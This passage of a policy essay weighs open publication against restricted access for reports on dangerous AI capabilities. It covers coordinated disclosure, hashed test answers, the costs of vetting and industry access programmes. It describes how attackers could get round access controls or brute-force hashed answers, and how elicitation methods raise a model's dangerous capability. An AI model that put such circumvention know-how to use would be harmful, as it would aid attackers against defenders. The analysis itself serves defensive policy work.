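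The main downside he considered was that better information might speed up AI development by attracting investment and helping researchers. He made what he called "a wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large. He argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest already knew what models could do, so published findings mostly informed everyone else.

Christiano also thought faster progress now would be partly offset by slower progress later, because companies would already have made the easy improvements. Suppose, as he guessed for AI agents, that speeding up AI by one day now slows it by half a day later. If a day of preparation later is worth two days now, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it is worth four, the net gain to society is equivalent to one day now. He thought time would become much more valuable for policy as AI systems grew more powerful, but he accepted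 that the later slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 days.

METR's assessment in November 2026 fits one part of his argument, because its conclusions prompted a parliamentary committee to investigate within weeks. He expected information about capabilities to cause this kind of political reaction. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the company worries more about acceleration than he did, though it also has a commercial reason to keep the information from competitors.

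The biggest difficulty in applying his estimate to capability reports is that he was thinking mostly about AI systems escaping human control. He compared the benefits of sharing with the harm from faster progress, but left out the harm from helping someone plan a biological attack or break into a hospital's network. If faster progress does 1 unit of harm and sharing brings 5 to 10 units of benefit, misuse would have to do another 4 to 9 units of harm to reverse his conclusion. He gives no reason to think misuse does more or less harm than that. His point about who learns from published findings is also less reassuring here, because most attackers are outsiders too.

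Christiano's argument is stronger for test results than for elicitation methods. A regulator can act on the news that a free model has become dangerous without knowing how to get the most out of it, while an attacker benefits directly from the method. Christiano was willing to publish some of these methods with the results, whereas the Forum's members would share them only with trusted groups. He also rejected withholding information as the safe default, because limiting public understanding of AI could lead to a catastrophe. Evaluators who follow the Forum's precautionary rule consider the harm that publishing a detail might do, but they don't have to estimate the harm of withholding a warning.

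## Access controls for a collection and their costs to defenders

The operator of a collection also has to weigh the harm of releasing information against the harm of withholding it. The operator has less control than the publishers do, because the original reports stay online even if the collection is restricted. Restricting access can therefore withhold only what the collection adds to those reports, and defenders lose some of that along with attackers.

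### Seven ways to run the six-report collection

All six reports about Model M are on their publishers' websites. An attacker wants to learn which free model is the most capable, how to get more out of it and which safeguards it lacks. The collection's operator has at least seven options for controlling access.

| Option | Mechanisms it blocks | How an attacker gets round it | What a breach exposes | Defenders who lose out |
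|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication of all six reports | None | No need to | Nothing new | None |
| Delayed release, with each report added after six months | All five, but only for recent reports | Waits, or finds the new report on its publisher's website | Recent reports that are already public | Anyone who has to act quickly, such as a hospital's security team |
| Combined figures without model names | All except completeness, because trends stay visible | Reads the originals, or matches a distinctive figure to one of them | The table behind the figures | Anyone who needs to know which model is dangerous, such as a regulator |
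| Index of links, with no copies or rankings | Prominence | Follows six links | Nothing new | People who need to search the full text, or want a report that its publisher has removed |
| Vetted access | All five, for people who fail or never apply | Poses as a defender, steals an account or finds the originals | All six reports, any unpublished material and the list of approved users | Small teams, newcomers, journalists and others who don't fit the criteria |
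| Monitored reading room, with three reports a month | Completeness, and part of gathering and association | Returns next month, brings a friend or finds the other three online | All six reports and a record of who read what | People who live far away or need every report at once |
| Full closure | All five, for everyone except the operator's staff | Finds the originals, or recruits an insider | All six reports and anything publishers shared in confidence | Everyone outside the organisation |

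A limit of three reports a month, similar to the limit on chemical plants in federal reading rooms, would give little protection here. Of the 20 ways to choose three reports from six, 12 include a matching pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6), so a reader who chose at random would have a 60% chance of learning one of the three facts on the first visit, and could read the other reports a month later. The operator could forbid anyone to read both report 3 and report 4, but only after noticing that they match, and a reader could still find report 4 online.

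Leaving out names may not hide much either. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested removing developers' names from some shared safety reports, but warned that readers might infer the developer from the tests it ran. It would be safer for the operator to publish only the average score of all free models each year, because nobody could match that figure to Model M. A regulator could still see that the models were improving, but not which one to worry about.

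An index links to reports instead of copying them, so publishers can still limit what its readers see. If the publisher of report 4 rounds its scores, everyone who follows the link sees the rounded scores, whereas a copy preserves the exact ones. The disadvantage is that defenders lose the report if its publisher takes it down.

As with the chemical database that hackers entered in 2024, a break-in does the most damage if the collection holds unpublished details.

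### Warning defenders before publication

All seven options come into play after the reports are out. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, wanted to act earlier. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Their proposal has three roles:

- *Finders* discover that a model can do something dangerous. They include developers, outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers.
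- A *coordinator*, ideally a US government office, receives the finders' reports and passes the serious ones on.
- *Defenders* respond. They include government agencies, AI companies, and businesses such as those that make DNA to order.

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. It tells a coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

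Coordinated disclosure gives defenders time only if attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Once the six reports are out, attackers can know about Model M's capability and get the model. Disclosure would have had to begin before the developer released the model or, for the elicitation method, before the evaluator published report 3.

A coordinator could also check new findings against other publishers' reports, a job that current rules assign to no one. An office that received report 3 in draft and already had report 4 might notice the matching score. However, O'Brien and colleagues advised the coordinator to collect only what it needed to direct each report to the right agency, partly because it would be a target for theft. Collecting less would limit the damage from a break-in, but the office might then never receive the routine scores in report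 4, making dangerous combinations like this one harder to spot.

The office would need an estimated 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This estimate doesn't include the cost of responding to what the reports reveal.

They also saw a tradeoff in giving independent researchers access to models. Giving more researchers access makes it more likely that someone will discover a problem, but it also means more people could reveal it. Excluding them is also risky, because someone who finds a problem and has no trusted place to report it may simply publish it.

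A later memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security And Public Safety* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee), recommended giving the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The US government's Gold Eagle programme has a similar role for software flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government had promised too much but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

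Kolt and colleagues propose that developers send governments the most information, including how they train their models. Other developers and independent experts would get only the parts about risks and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any, which gives them a reason to take part. The independent experts would need very good information security, which a two-person research group may not be able to afford.

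*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) extended the idea from security flaws to other unintended behaviour by AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that researchers often didn't know which one to use. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the lack of anonymity in the rest could deter someone who fears losing their job.

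Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send the same report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. This is especially useful when one trick defeats the safeguards of many models, because the finder would otherwise have to contact every developer separately. But more organisations then hold the details before anyone has fixed the problem.

### Sharing a test without its answers

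Evaluators sometimes want other people to run a test whose answers would be dangerous to publish. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions with answers scrambled by a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them.

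The experts and an auditor create the test in four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, then hashes each answer together with its question.
2. The auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their own answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree, without ever seeing an answer.
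4. The auditor publishes these questions with the hashed answers. A developer can hash its model's answers and count the matches.

The answers have to be exact, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. The standard name of a chemical would work, but an explanation of a laboratory technique wouldn't. The answers must also be hard to guess. If a question has a yes-or-no answer, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

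Bricman recommended a deliberately slow hash function, which takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names would need up to a week to find one answer, and would have to start again for the next question. But 1,000 cores would finish the list in ten minutes, and if an AI model narrowed it to 100 likely names, one core would finish in under two hours. Bricman replied that a model this good at guessing already contains part of the knowledge. That is reasonable, but it means the protection weakens as models improve.

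A developer can still lie about its score, and readable questions can create an attention hazard. Bricman cites a 2004 article in The Atlantic about an al-Qaeda hard drive. The article suggests that the group took up biological weapons only after "the enemy drew their attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, but it involves repeated public warnings, which resemble a prominent ranking of dangerous models more than a searchable archive.

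Bricman suggested adding harmless questions as decoys, but these make the results harder to interpret. If only ten of 100 questions matter, a model could score 90% and get all ten wrong.

Hashing could help with reports 1 and 2 by letting a regulator run the same test on a new model without holding the answers. It couldn't hide the link between reports 3 and 4, because there are only 1,001 possible scores between 0 and 100 to one decimal place, and an attacker could try them all in under 17 hours on one core.

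### When does vetting pay for itself?

Suppose a successful attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and 200 defenders could use the collection. Access would let each of them prevent 0.05 units of harm on average. If vetting shuts out 160 of them, 160 × 0.05 = 8 units of harm that they would have prevented will occur.

If vetting cuts the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1.5%, it saves 0.5% of 1,000, or 5 units. This is less than the 8 units lost to vetting, so vetting does more harm than good. If it cuts the chance to 0.5%, it saves 15 units and is worthwhile. It breaks even if it cuts the chance to 1.2%.

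More generally, let *d* be how much vetting reduces the chance of an attack, *H* the harm from an attack, *n* the number of defenders shut out and *v* the average value of access to each. Vetting is worthwhile if *d* × *H* > *n* × *v*. The table starts from the case in which vetting isn't worthwhile and changes one number at a time until the two sides are equal.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value | How well anyone knows it |
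|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of an attack (*d*) | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | Hardly at all, because nobody has publicly traced an attack to capability reports |
| Harm from a successful attack (*H*) | 1,000 units | 1,600 units | Very roughly, since it could range from a stolen password to a pandemic |
| Value of access per defender (*v*) | 0.05 units | About 0.03 units | Poorly, although an operator could ask users what they did with the reports |
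| Defenders shut out (*n*) | 160 | 100 | Best of the four, because an operator can count refusals, though not people who never apply |

The least-known input is how much vetting reduces the chance of an attack. That reduction can't exceed the risk the collection adds. In an earlier invented example, an attacker searching by hand had a 5% chance of linking the elicitation method to Model M without a collection and a 90% chance with one. For an attacker with an AI agent, the chances were 80% and 95%. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 2% with open access and is proportional to the chance of making the link.

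If attackers searched by hand, perfect vetting would cut the chance of an attack from 2% to about 0.1%. This would save about 19 units, well above the 8 units that defenders would lose. If attackers had AI agents, perfect vetting would cut the chance only to about 1.7% and save about 3 units. But defenders could use AI agents too, so they would lose less by being shut out. Vetting would become worthwhile again if defenders lost less than about 0.02 units each on average.

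An average can also be misleading when a few people matter much more than the rest. If one of the 160 maintains a program that thousands of hospitals use, denying that person access could do more harm than denying it to the other 159 combined.

### Who fails vetting

The best evidence on vetting comes from programmes that give security workers access to powerful AI models with fewer safeguards. These models are more dangerous than a collection of reports, so the collection's operator could reasonably vet applicants less strictly. The companies running the programmes don't appear to publish how many applicants they refuse, but their rules give some idea of who would struggle to get access.

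On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another access programme and created three levels of access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* says the lowest level is open to regional hospitals, local utilities, small security firms and volunteer programmers, and that Anthropic aims to reply within a few days. Individual researchers need a record of reporting flaws, which a newcomer won't have. Only organisations can apply for the middle level, and reviews take weeks. The highest level is for verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review these organisations.

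Passing the easiest check may not give defenders enough access to do their work. In a test involving simulated attacks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every attempt with the ordinary public version of its model, 46 of 50 at the lowest level of access, and none at the middle level. Anthropic lists independent researchers as eligible only for the lowest level, so those who need to try out realistic attacks are limited to the level at which most attempts were blocked.

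Anthropic also required users to let it keep their data so that it could look for misuse, although it planned an alternative for some organisations. Similar monitoring of a collection could discourage legitimate readers.

Before published rules existed, access depended partly on persistence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. By June, more than 200 companies and governments had it or were about to get it. Lobbying favours organisations with money and contacts. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, argued for public eligibility rules, which would at least let a small team find out why it did not qualify.

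OpenAI took a similar approach. It gave early access to a more permissive model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and planned to widen access over time. But Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Some people who fail vetting can benefit indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme that lets approved security companies use OpenAI's restricted models in services they sell. A hospital that can afford such a service could get some of the protection without applying for access itself. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help volunteer programmers secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities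 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A collection's operator could similarly let approved groups write warnings for everyone else.

Access rules can exclude trustworthy defenders because of their nationality. In June 2026, President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, so American defenders lost access too, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A similar rule for a collection run from the United States would shut out every foreign defender. Those in poorer countries would probably suffer most, because they are less likely to be able to afford help from an approved company. No published figures appear to exist on how applicants from poorer countries fare in vetting.

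Journalists are also a poor fit for these programmes. The lowest level of Anthropic's scheme covers tasks such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, and a reporter who wants to check a developer's safety claims does neither. The chemical reading rooms avoid this problem by admitting anyone who shows identification, whatever their reason.

### What secrecy does to checking and trust

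Restricting a collection reduces the number of people who can find mistakes in it. For example, outsiders could correct the impression that o3 was no better at virology than o1, because both OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores were public. If the scores had been in a closed collection, only the operator's staff could have compared them.

The dispute over Fable 5 was harder for the public to judge. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. If he was right, the restriction had little benefit, because attackers could use another model. But people who hadn't seen the analysis had to decide whether to trust Stamos or the government, and Stamos wasn't disinterested, because he also worked for an AI security company.

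Confidentiality rules can discourage people inside a company from helping outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026). The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

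Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the communications. But the dispute suggests that anyone running a restricted collection should tell users in advance whom they may talk to about a problem. Otherwise, a cautious user who notices a dangerous error may say nothing.

### The best case for restriction

Restricting access makes the most sense for material that isn't already public. The publisher of report 3 might never put its elicitation method online but might share it with vetted groups, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. A restricted collection could then give defenders more information than an open one, and attackers couldn't rebuild it with a search engine.

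Judge Warren argued in the hydrogen bomb case that too much secrecy is easier to correct than too little. His argument also applies to a collection of capability reports, and it is stronger for elicitation methods that will work on downloaded models for years than for rankings that soon go out of date.

A few well-placed defenders may also protect everyone else. If the 40 people who pass vetting include the makers of widely used software, their fixes will reach many of the 160 who fail. Project Glasswing suggests that such fixes can be slow. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but its public record listed only 202 flaws as fixed, according to an analysis that Todd cites. The record included only 2,736 of the findings, so more flaws may have been fixed.

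Supporters of restriction can also point to how much harm a biological attack might do. If an attack did 1,000,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, vetting would break even by cutting the chance of an attack by 1 in 125,000. But defenders' work would also be worth more if it helped prevent the same attack. Greater potential harm therefore strengthens the case for vetting only if vetting hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.

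### The best case for openness

Open access makes the most sense for a collection that contains only published reports. Restricting access to one has a limited benefit that will probably shrink as AI agents improve, but the operator has to keep paying for vetting and defenders have to keep applying for access.

An operator also cannot know in advance which defenders will matter. The person who notices an error in a safety claim could be a student, a journalist or an engineer at a small hospital. Many such people would never apply for access, just as few people ever asked to see local chemical records.

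If one approved user leaked the collection to a criminal forum, attackers would have it, while defenders who had failed vetting and obeyed the rules still would not.

As a compromise between the two cases, an operator could publish test scores openly and share elicitation methods only with vetted groups. For the six reports, this would mean removing the method from report 3 before publication. A regulator would still learn from the remaining scores that Model M was more dangerous than its ordinary test results suggested, but attackers would also learn that a method existed.
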